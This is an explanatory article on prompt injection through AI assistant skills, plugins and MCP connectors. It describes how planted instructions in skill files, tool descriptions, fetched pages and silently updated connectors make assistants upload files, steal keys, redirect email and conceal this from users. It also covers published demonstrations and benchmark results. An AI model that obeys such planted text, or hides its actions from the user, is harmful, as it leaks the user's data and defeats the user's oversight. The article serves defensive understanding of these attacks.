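# Prompt injection through third-party skills, plugins and connectors for AI assistants

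## Skills, plugins, connectors and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which an attacker's text makes the model act against the wishes of the company that runs the software or the person using it. The attacker may be the user or a third party whose text reaches the model another way. One way is through an extension, which is a skill, plugin or connector that a person adds to an AI assistant to extend what it can do. Extensions are often written by strangers, and the assistant treats much of the text inside them as instructions. If an attacker wrote that text or changed it later, the assistant may follow the attacker's instructions using whatever access the user has granted. For an office worker, that access can include a mailbox, a file store and the company's customer records.

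### How an assistant turns text into actions

An assistant here means a language model connected to tools, so it can act for a user as well as answer questions. The model takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that launched the company's first extensions, a model on its own can only emit text, and another process has to carry out any instruction in that text. That process is ordinary software that sits between the model and the outside world.

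Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant to find a client's latest contract and mail a summary to a colleague. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant. Next are the tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when to call it, and the names and descriptions of any installed skills. The manager's request comes last. The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here, the file store search) and the values to pass to it (the client's name). The software runs the search and adds the result, the wording of the contract, to the context. The model reads the updated context and proposes its next call, this time to the mail tool. The loop continues until the model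 produces an answer instead of a tool call.

By the second pass, the context holds text from at least four sources: the assistant's vendor, the tools' developers, the manager, and whoever drafted the contract. The software can block a tool call or show the manager an approval prompt, a dialog for allowing or refusing an action. But the model selects which call to make, based on everything in the context at once.

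### What people add to their assistants

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts included. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. The main file, SKILL.md, has a name and a description followed by instructions in plain language, so writing one doesn't require programming. Anthropic's *Introducing Agent Skills* (2025) mentions brand guidelines as one use. If an office worker adds a skill containing their employer's guidelines, the assistant loads it whenever a request for slides or a brochure seems to match.

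Connectors let an assistant use outside services. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes connectors that let the assistant search and send Gmail messages, manage a calendar and save files to Google Drive for a user. According to Anthropic's general guide to connectors, the assistant inherits each person's permissions from the connected service. It can therefore reach anything a salesperson can open, but not a payroll folder that the salesperson cannot. A custom connector that uses a shared login can reach whatever that login can.

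A plugin is an installable package that may bundle skills, connectors and other parts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Cowork gets plugins that turn Claude into a specialized assistant* describes a plugin for sales staff that connects the assistant to the company's customer database and knowledge base and adds commands for researching customers and following up on calls. Some plugins also contain code, and Anthropic warns in its plugin documentation that certain components can run commands on the user's computer. Installing one plugin can therefore add instructions, access to company data and a program.

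Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets assistants discover and call outside tools. Connecting M assistants to N services used to take up to M × N separate integrations, so three assistants and ten services could need thirty. With MCP, each assistant and each service implements the standard once, for a total of thirteen implementations. An office worker uses MCP without seeing its name, for example when linking an assistant to Slack. A program called an MCP server supplies a list of the actions it offers, with a description of each, and the assistant's software passes those descriptions to the model.

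Vendors use different terms. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* calls the link to a service such as Slack an "app", and a plugin bundles apps with skills. In its example, a plugin gathers progress from Slack and the project tracker Linear and drafts a weekly update, with a skill to keep the format consistent.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, someone might message a company's support bot to make it drop its restrictions or reveal its system prompt. Researchers mostly assumed the attacker was the user until *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) examined attacks in which someone else supplies the prompt, and named them indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, the attacker leaves text where the assistant is likely to fetch it, such as on a web page or in an email. The victim's own request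 then brings the text into the assistant's context, so the attacker never has to interact with the assistant.

Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection on working products, including Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4. When a user had the chat open in a browser sidebar, instructions on the page could steer it even if the user couldn't see them. They also described an attack they thought possible in future systems, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and emails it out, with no human involvement after the first message arrives.

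*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a plainer example. A recruiter uses a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may follow that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter meant the CV only as material to judge.

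The distinction between direct and indirect injection does not fit extensions neatly. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack direct when the attacker writes the hostile text into SKILL.md, and indirect when a skill fetches that text from elsewhere. By the earlier criterion, both are indirect because the attacker does not talk to the assistant in either case. Anyone comparing published results has to check which definition each paper uses. The term "planted instruction" covers the attacker's text whether it is inside an extension or in content that an extension fetches.

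### Why no boundary separates instructions from data

Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language programs use to query them, and programmers found a fix. A carelessly written website builds a query by joining a visitor's text to a command, such as "find the customer whose name is" followed by whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead of a name can get the database to run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and passes the visitor's text separately, as a value. The database never parses the value as part of the command, so it treats a hostile fragment as a name and finds no matching customer.

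In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) draws the same lesson from the telephone network. Switches once took commands over the same channel that carried callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could operate them. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel, where whistles could no longer reach them.

A language model receives instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens. Vendors label the parts of a context and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a fetched web page, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and the training instils only a tendency, which clever wording can sometimes overcome. David C lists the main lines of research (detecting injection attempts, training models to put real instructions first, marking which text is data) and argues that each tries to impose a distinction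 between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. On that view, developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. David C advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can always talk into misusing its privileges, and to assume that the worst outcome of an injection is the same as giving the attacker the model's tools.

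Attacks through skills are harder to prevent than attacks by email. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop an attack by email, because an assistant asked to summarise an email should treat it as data. But a skill consists of instructions by design, and Anthropic's documentation describes a plugin's skills and commands as "instructions Claude follows". A malicious sentence in a skill would therefore be trusted along with the legitimate ones. Telling them apart requires knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and Li and colleagues argue that the short description at the top of the file is too weak a specification to check against.

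### From ChatGPT plugins to ClawHub

Greshake and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on 23 March, with early partners including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. At the launch, OpenAI reported that its red team, testers who attack a product before release, had found ways that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. Few developers or users adopted the plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

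Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and other business systems. Agent Skills followed on 16 October 2025, in Anthropic's launch post, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot among them. The word "plugin" also came back with its newer meaning of a bundle: OpenAI moved its directory of apps into a plugin directory on 9 July 2026, according to Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?*

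Each format asked less of its authors than the one before. The comparison below follows Li and colleagues.

| | ChatGPT plugins (2023) | MCP (2024) | Agent Skills (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author supplies | A fixed list of web requests, with descriptions | A program that offers tools, with a structured description of each | Free-form instructions, often with scripts |
| Where the code runs | The provider's servers | A remote server or the user's computer | An isolated environment or the user's computer, depending on the product |
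| Review before publication | Mandatory | None required | None required in the major community marketplaces |

Li and colleagues seem generous in crediting the 2023 plugins with a structural separation of instructions and data. The fixed list limited which requests a plugin could make, and so limited the damage a misled model could do through it. But the plugin's documentation still entered the model's context as text, and OpenAI's own testers had found injection.

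In early 2026, OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own machines, spread quickly together with ClawHub, a marketplace (a public site or registry of extensions) from which it installs skills and plugins. A single plugin can add many capabilities. ClawHub's *RADAAR*, which manages social media accounts, includes 94 tools, one of which sends messages from the user's inbox. Attackers then targeted OpenClaw's users, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. By November, Perry (2026) was treating the assistant as a concern for corporate security departments in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*.

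### The parties, and three ways an extension turns hostile

Five parties affect what an extension can do. The user installs it and gives it access. The extension author writes its text and code, and can usually change them later. The marketplace decides what to list and how much to check. The assistant's vendor trains or chooses the model, writes the system prompt and determines which actions need approval. An employer, if there is one, can restrict its staff's choices. For example, Anthropic lets the owner of a company account allow a connector to search mail but not send it, and OpenAI leaves plugin uploads off by default for members of enterprise workspaces. Employers can also increase exposure by requiring a plugin that the user did not choose and cannot remove.

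These roles overlap, since a vendor may also run a marketplace. Anthropic scans every version of the plugins in its directory and has a person review each new listing, but that review does not cover plugins that users upload or add from another marketplace.

In the simplest attack, the attacker writes the extension. They plant the malicious instruction in the first version, describe the extension as something useful, and wait for people to install it.

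An extension can also become malicious after people have installed it. Its author can publish a harmless version and alter it once enough people depend on it, or an outsider can use a stolen password to take over an honest author's account and do the same. Li and colleagues point out that a user's approval is tied to a skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so it still applies after the text changes. In Anthropic's apps, once a new version of a marketplace plugin has synced from its source, it reaches the user's account automatically, without requiring approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 on attackers who cloned existing skills and only later added code that stole credentials.

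In the remaining route, the extension is honest, but the email, shared document or web page it fetches contains a planted instruction. To attack through a mail connector, an attacker may only need to send the victim a message. Skills can also be vulnerable when they refer the assistant to outside pages for guidance. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, relied on untrusted external sources of instructions; those skills accounted for 6.7 million installations. The standard advice to users, which Anthropic also gives, is to install skills only from trusted sources. This helps most against malicious authors. It helps less if a trusted source has been hijacked, and even a reputable company's mail connector will deliver messages from strangers, which may contain planted instructions.

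## How a skill file redirects an assistant

A planted instruction has no effect until the assistant's software loads it into the model's context. The software loads a skill's text in three stages, a design Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. This saves space when a user has installed dozens of skills, because the model reads the full instructions only for those a task seems to need. An attacker can exploit each stage differently.

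### What loads, and when

When a session starts, the software first loads the name and description of every installed skill, usually by copying them into the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a reference page on the format, this takes about 100 tokens per skill. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open standard, allows up to 1,024 characters for the description, enough for a paragraph. The description of a PDF skill might say that it can extract text, fill in forms and merge documents, and that the assistant should use it whenever the user mentions PDFs.

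An attacker who plants an instruction in the description reaches every session, even those in which nobody uses the skill. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer who studies the body of the file but skims the header has therefore checked the less consequential part. The description also influences whether the skill gets used. According to the Agent Skills guide for product developers, most products let the model decide and have no keyword rules of their own. An attacker can therefore word the description to match requests that involve valuable data, such as those about contracts or customers.

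OpenClaw lets a skill add whole files of guidance to the context at startup, before the user has typed anything, which gives attackers more opportunity to influence the assistant. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found 134 popular skills on ClawHub that use this type of feature, one of them with 221,000 downloads. The guidance in the researchers' attacks contained no direct order to do harm. In one example, it described a project's version history, the record of every past change to its files, as clutter that people routinely remove. When the user later asked the assistant to free up disk space, it deleted the histories of active projects.

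When the model matches a skill to the user's request, it calls a tool to read SKILL.md, and the whole body enters the context. The specification does not restrict the body's format and recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens, which is several pages. A sentence planted among pages of legitimate guidance can reach the model with the same authority as the rest.

Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the documentation for the coding assistant Claude Code, explains that once a skill's text loads, it stays in the conversation through later requests. When Claude Code replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, it restores the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to a combined limit. The Agent Skills guide recommends similar protection in other products, because an assistant that lost the instructions would get worse at its task without any visible error. But this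 protection also preserves planted instructions. A planted line that loaded in the morning, when the user wanted a slide changed, can still be in the context that afternoon, when they ask about a customer in the same conversation.

Other files load only if the body refers to them and the task requires them. A PDF skill might keep its advice on forms in a separate document, which the model opens when it has to fill in a form. The Agent Skills guide advises developers to let assistants read these files without an approval prompt, since constant prompts would interrupt the work. An attacker can therefore put instructions in one of these files, which a reviewer may never open and which the assistant can read without asking the user.

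Unlike documents, scripts can be used without entering the model's context, because the software runs them and gives the model only the output. Anthropic presents this as a way to save tokens, but it also means the model can run a program without knowing what the program does. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by security researchers at Cato CTRL in which a skill advertised as a GIF converter downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the assistant. A model can read a script before running it, but the format doesn't require this. The attacker also controls the output, which enters the context as text and can contain further instructions.

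A skill can leave instructions outside its own folder. Some assistants read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. If a malicious skill gets the assistant to add a line to that file, the assistant will load the line even in sessions that never use the skill, and the line will remain after the user deletes the skill.

### The October 2025 demonstration

Eight days after Anthropic launched Agent Skills, *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) showed that an attacker needs to change little in a skill to redirect an assistant. The researchers took a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint presentations and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. They also wrote the script, which uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

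They then asked Claude Code to change a slide in a sample presentation. Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill, and twice more for permission to run Python commands. The researchers chose the option to allow the action and not be asked again. Claude Code edited the slide and then ran the backup script without asking again, and the script uploaded the file. In its closing summary, the assistant reported that it had made a backup.

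The user's earlier approval of the slide editing also covered the upload because it applied to a type of command, whatever the command was for. Editing a slide normally involves Python commands, and the backup script was also a Python command.

Schmotz and colleagues found that the attack worked whether they put the planted instruction in the description or the body. It didn't need a separate script, although a script made the assistant's activity look more innocent because the user saw a call to a backup program instead of a request to an unfamiliar web address. The paper shows that the attack is possible on a real product, but not how often it would succeed. It reports that the upload "usually" went through without further approval but gives no count of runs.

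The researchers next uploaded the altered skill to the web version of Claude, which allowed outgoing connections only to package managers, the services from which programs download components. The script's upload to the attacker's server therefore failed. The researchers then changed the attack so that the assistant's answer included a link whose address contained a password from the presentation's last slide. Opening the link would send the password to whoever ran the site, because the network limit didn't apply to the user's browser. In principle, the address could have held anything the model had read while editing.

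Network limits also differ between products. According to Anthropic, skills have no network access when developers run them through its API. In the web version, access depends on the settings the user or administrator chooses. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

Schmotz and colleagues state that the attack depends on the user not checking every line of the skill and its scripts, and on the user selecting "don't ask again", which people who see many approval prompts have good reason to do. The web attack doesn't need the earlier approval for an upload, but the user must open the link.

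How far an approval carries over depends on its wording. According to Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, and the saved rule covers only what the option named. But a rule can name a whole family of commands. Approving every command that begins with "python" would also allow a script that uploads files, whereas approving one particular slide-editing script would not. For shell commands, the rule also persists into future sessions in the same project, so a user may have granted the relevant approval weeks before the malicious skill arrives.

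A skill in Claude Code may also not need the user's earlier approval, because its header can list tools that the assistant may use without asking. The list applies until the user's next message. Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to review these lists. Rules that forbid an action or require the assistant to ask first still take precedence, and an employer can make Claude Code ignore the lists in personal and project skills. Without such rules, the attack depends mainly on nobody having read the skill closely.

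Li and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a consent gap. A user who installs a skill has in mind the actions it declares, but the skill's instructions can call for anything the assistant can do. The attacker uses the actions that are possible but undeclared. In the PowerPoint demonstration, the skill declared that it would edit slides, but not that it would upload them to a stranger's server.

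Li and colleagues describe installing a skill as granting all of *A*, with no confirmation of individual actions. That is not entirely true of Claude Code, which asked for permission three times during the demonstration. These prompts were not an effective safeguard because they requested permission to run Python, and the user had no reason to connect that with an upload.

### Instructions in conflict with instructions

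An attacker who uses email may need to reword an instruction many times before the model follows it. Schmotz and colleagues argue that a skill makes this unnecessary, because the model typically treats every line in it as an instruction. The model followed a plain request for a backup.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) developed this argument into a benchmark, *SKILL-INJECT*. Some assistants carried out planted instructions in up to 80% of its tests. The paper describes the problem as instructions conflicting with other instructions. A defence that flags or ignores any instructions in data would reject an entire skill file. For a skill, they write, the concern is whether any of its instructions are bad.

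The benchmark contains 30 attacks that are harmful in any context and 41 whose harmfulness depends on the context. One of the 30 is a ransomware attack planted in a skill for Python programming. A guideline that claims to protect the user's data directs the assistant to lock the user's documents with passwords, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals.

Those 41 are harder to judge because people write skills to give a model information it doesn't have. A company's skill for expense claims might include a step that looks odd to an outsider, such as sending a copy of every receipt to an external accountant. The model has no other information about how that company handles receipts, so if an attacker had written the same step with a different address, the model might not be able to tell from the file alone.

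### The same line in two offices

The benchmark reuses the PowerPoint backup example to show this. The planted line is an instruction to send a copy of each changed document to "our central server". If an office has such a server and requires a backup after every change, an assistant that skipped the line would be neglecting its job. But in an office where staff may not send files to outside services, and where the address belongs to an attacker, following the same line would let the attacker steal the documents.

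To test whether assistants take account of the difference, Schmotz and colleagues added a company policy to the system prompt. One version approved backups to the central server and required one after every file change. The other prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations or without proper logging, and required violations to be reported to the security officer. They count sending the file as correct under the first policy and as a security failure under the second. Without a policy, they treat sending it as ambiguous, because penalising it heavily could favour assistants that refuse legitimate work.

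The policies leave more unspecified than the researchers suggest. In the backup example, neither version of the policy gives the approved server's address. The skill supplies both the name "central server" and the address, so an attacker only has to use a name the company trusts. An assistant that followed the permitting policy could still send every presentation to the attacker. To prevent this, the policy would have to specify the address, and something would have to check the skill's address against it.

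Information sent to the correct address can still be a leak. The researchers draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges each movement of information by the norms of its setting: who is sharing what, with whom and under what conditions. In their example, an instruction to share a summary with the team is ordinary when the assistant is editing internal documentation, but following it causes a leak when the material includes passwords or confidential files. The office, skill and destination can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an assistant would need to know what the document contains and who is entitled to see it, and someone using an assistant at home may have no written policy for it to consult.

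### Instructions that a skill retrieves

So far the planted instruction has been in the header or body of SKILL.md. Li and colleagues call this direct injection in their taxonomy, first published in April 2026. In their indirect category, the instruction is in outside content that the skill fetches, and the skill itself may be benign. An instruction in a secondary file that comes with the skill doesn't fit either definition exactly, but a reviewer can read it before installation, as in the direct case.

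Retrieved text may not exist yet when a user reviews the skill. For example, a presentation skill might get the latest brand guidelines from a design agency's website. An office worker reads the whole skill, finds nothing wrong and installs it. A month later, someone breaks into the agency's site and adds the backup line to the guidelines. The skill file hasn't changed, so checking it again would reveal nothing. But the next time the worker asks for a slide, the assistant reads the altered page alongside the skill's own instructions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a trustworthy skill can become compromised if the outside sources it uses change.

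Li and colleagues classify direct injection as an open problem, but judge that developers can reduce indirect injection without changing the standard. The distinction has some basis, since labels and training give at least partial protection against instructions in a fetched page, but a product can't treat SKILL.md as data without making skills useless.

However, the more hopeful assessment doesn't fit skills that fetch their instructions. An assistant has to follow brand guidelines, for example, because treating them only as data would produce slides in the wrong style. Once a skill directs the assistant to follow an outside page, whoever controls that page can give it instructions with much the same authority as the skill's author, and can change them after every review.

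## How plugins and connectors carry instructions

A skill's full text loads only when a task seems to need it. A connector's text normally loads as soon as the user turns the connector on, because the model can only choose tools that are described in its context. A plugin that bundles a skill with a connector adds text to the context in both ways.

### From connection to answer

Suppose an accounts clerk adds a connector that checks suppliers' bank details. The clerk finds it in a directory, reads a sentence or two about it, signs in and approves the connection. The assistant's software then requests a list of the connector's tools from its server. For each tool, the server sends a name, a description in ordinary language and a description of each input, such as the supplier's account number.

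MCP does not limit the length or content of tool descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined eleven frameworks (ready-made software for connecting models to tools) and OpenAI's API used without a framework. All twelve set-ups passed the descriptions to the model without checking them for planted instructions.

When the clerk asks about a supplier, the model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions of all the connected tools, including those from other connectors. The server's result then enters the same context as more text.

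An attacker can plant instructions at several points in this exchange.

| Text | When the model uses it | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions from the server | Throughout the conversation | Whoever controls the server |
| Tool descriptions | When choosing a tool | Whoever controls the server |
| Input descriptions | When filling in a call | Whoever controls the server |
| Results | After a call | Whoever controls the server, and anyone whose content the connector fetches |

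The clerk sees much less than this. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI suppliers for corporate customers, lists 19 tools in Dropbox's connector for Claude. The connector's short description mentions searching, organising, saving and sharing files, but not that one of the tools deletes them. Assistants also tend to hide the details of each tool call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that all but one of the applications tested showed short summaries by default, with the inputs and results collapsed.

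The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses them and ask the user to confirm operations. An application could do all of this by showing only the tools' names. The specification requires applications to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are labels that describe the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data.

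### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. They built a tool that supposedly added two numbers. In its description, they instructed the model to first read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool in an extra input that the sum didn't need. One file held settings for the user's other connectors, often including passwords, and the other held a private key for logging in to other machines. They also instructed the model not to mention the files and to talk about arithmetic instead.

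Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected the tool to Cursor, a coding assistant, and used it for a simple addition. Cursor read both files and sent their contents to the tool's server. The tool didn't need permission to open files because Cursor already had it.

Cursor showed an approval prompt before running the tool. But the prompt gave only a simplified name for the tool, and even the expanded view left out the part of the input that contained the key, so the user thought they were approving an addition.

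Showing users the whole description would help, but what an application displays can still differ from what the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines descriptions containing characters that reach the model but don't appear on screen. These characters may matter less in practice than ordinary text that the application never displays. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks classed as Unicode encoding failed in all 209 scored runs.

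### When one tool redirects another

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted one provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one provided another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked Cursor to email a different recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

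Cursor never called the adding tool, so the activity log showed only the trusted email tool. The changed recipient was visible only in the inputs to the email tool. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer call this shadowing. It works because the descriptions from all the servers share one context, and nothing stops one tool's description from giving instructions about another tool. The mail service receives a properly authorised request from the user's own assistant, so there is little reason for it to be rejected.

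A connector's risk depends on more than what it can access, because shadowing lets its description influence how the assistant uses other connectors. For example, a currency converter can't open a clerk's mailbox, but if the clerk has connected both, the converter's description can influence how the assistant uses the mailbox. Each new connector therefore adds another party who could misuse the existing ones.

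Concern about injection and fraudulent email through extensions predates MCP, going back to OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT plugins in 2023.

### Tool poisoning in tests

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools between them. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine list and gave the model an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. If the model called the poisoned tool, they counted that as a failed attack, because a call to an unfamiliar tool would be easier to notice.

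The attacks took three forms. The most successful used a poisoned description to change an input to a genuine tool, such as the recipient of an email, and worked in 46.7% of tests on average. Attacks that disguised the poisoned tool as something the user had asked for, such as a clock, and sent the model to a different tool worked in 36.7%. Attacks that disguised the description as a background rule, such as a security check before any file operation, worked in 26.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for a model to recognise as an attack because the rest of the call is what the user wanted.

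The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings and was highest, at 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of tests. Those models are now old, and the benchmark recorded which calls they proposed, not whether any data was stolen. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

One of the paper's smaller experiments shows that the location of a planted instruction matters. Wang and colleagues took attacks that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. One model, which had followed 41.8% of the attacks written for descriptions, followed only 0.1% of the relocated ones. According to the researchers, a tool result is the newest text in the context, so the model is likely to act immediately on an order there. A tool description is one of many, and an order in it has little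 effect unless the order specifies when it applies.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test that actually carried out the assistants' tool calls. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in each of the twelve set-ups, for 9,720 combinations. Each assistant had a legitimate server that could read files and make web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a marked secret. A separate test server stood in for the attacker's website and recorded anything that reached it.

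The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of scored runs, and success rates ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The choice of framework usually made much less difference than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name. This blocked attacks in which the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool, even though Pydantic AI wasn't checking the descriptions for malicious content.

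The secret reached the test server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, but that count may understate the danger. In another 1,067, the model put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those dummy tools never contacted the website, but in a real attack the malicious server would already have received the call's contents. All the scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have resisted them partly because they had seen similar attacks in training.

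There is much less evidence of tool poisoning outside the laboratory. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned source code for 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry and found no overt cases. The scan looked for patterns like those in published attacks and would have missed disguised attacks. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it covered, and a remote server may not run the code its developer has published. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that attackers had used these techniques against a growing range of business assistants that year, but gave no details of any affected organisation. The attack works on some current models, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often criminals use it.

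### Connectors that change after approval

The assistant's software gets tool descriptions from the connector's server, usually once per session in the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested. Whoever controls the server can therefore change a description after the user has approved the connector, and the assistant will receive the new text in its next session without the user installing anything. Invariant Labs calls such a malicious change a "rug pull".

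Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical finance team. The team's assistant can use a list of approved suppliers, an Outlook mailbox and an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the assistant reviews and approves the service. Later, an update to the service changes the tool description but not the tool's name or the summary shown to users. The new description contains an instruction for the model to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them with each check, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the assistant gives a plausible answer and sends the invoice summary to the attacker, taking only steps it has permission to take.

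The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers notify the assistant's software when their list of tools changes. This helps honest developers keep assistants up to date, but a malicious server can omit the notification. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the software has no built-in way to detect a changed definition on its own. Invariant Labs recommended in 2025 that the software store a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) of each approved description and check whether later versions match. None of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared descriptions this way.

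Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit replied that the assistant's software should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes one of the frameworks, replied that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server provides. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes servers as trusted. Microsoft's reply is reasonable for a server that a company runs itself, but less convincing for a connector run by a stranger, because the user decided to trust the connector before it changed and may never learn of the change.

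Legitimate connectors change often, which makes malicious changes harder to spot. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which drew press coverage in July 2026, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 (37%) had changed. PromptArmor counted changes to what a connector could do, its instructions to the model, the information it requested and where it sent that information.

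| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tool on an existing connector | 1,686 tools |
| Rewritten tool description | 1,127 descriptions |
| Different inputs accepted by a tool | 664 tools |
| Connector began giving the model general instructions | 283 connectors |
| New permission requested from the outside service | 86 permissions |
| Different network address | 50 connectors |
| Read-only connector gained tools that create, edit or delete | 21 connectors |
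| Tool reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 tools |
| New way to appear, such as an interactive panel | 8 connectors |

In Claude, the connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, went from 5 tools to 31, and the number that could make changes rose from 1 to 15. Someone who had approved it mainly for reading boards now had an assistant that could create documents and delete items. A connector generally has to ask the user for consent again if it needs wider permissions from the outside service, but a new tool or description that relies on permissions already granted may not trigger a new request.

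According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT introduced a field for general instructions during the study, and the number of connectors using it rose from none in early May to 283 by the end of June. Most used it to help the model work with the connector. But Aleph's connector included an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool gave a poor result, and PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. An honest developer can therefore cause a leak by writing instructions without considering what data the assistant might be handling.

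PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and its study doesn't identify any of them as malicious. The 37% figure would probably be higher for connectors that were listed throughout the study. The two directories together grew from 1,442 connectors in early May to 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 in the sample probably arrived partway through and had less time to change.

Studies of the public MCP registry give different figures for how often entries change, partly because they measure different things. Kraishan looked at 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed all the registry's entries over 89 days and found that only 11.9% changed within 30 days and 3.3% had a new description. Those descriptions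 are public summaries of up to 100 characters. The registry doesn't record the longer tool descriptions that models read, so neither study could have detected the rewrites that PromptArmor counted.

Kraishan also found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, had changed hosts while keeping the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry can't distinguish a developer changing hosting companies from an attacker taking over the name, and MCP doesn't notify existing users that the host has changed.

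### Honest connectors and outsiders' text

A connector from a reputable company can have accurate descriptions that never change and still deliver an attacker's instructions. Suppose the accounts clerk asks the assistant which suppliers are waiting for a reply. The mail connector fetches recent messages, including one from a stranger that contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant. The software adds that paragraph to the context along with the rest of the mail. The connector has worked correctly, because its job is to return what people have written.

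The same can happen with a file connector when an outsider shares a document or adds a comment to one. A customer database may contain whatever visitors typed into the company's contact form.

A user who installs a malicious connector has misplaced their trust in whoever runs the server. Checking who that is, reading the tool descriptions and watching for changes could all have helped. A user of an honest mail connector may be right to trust the company that runs it and still be exposed to attacks from anyone who knows their email address. Inspecting the connector beforehand wouldn't reveal such an attack, just as it wouldn't for a skill that fetches outside pages.

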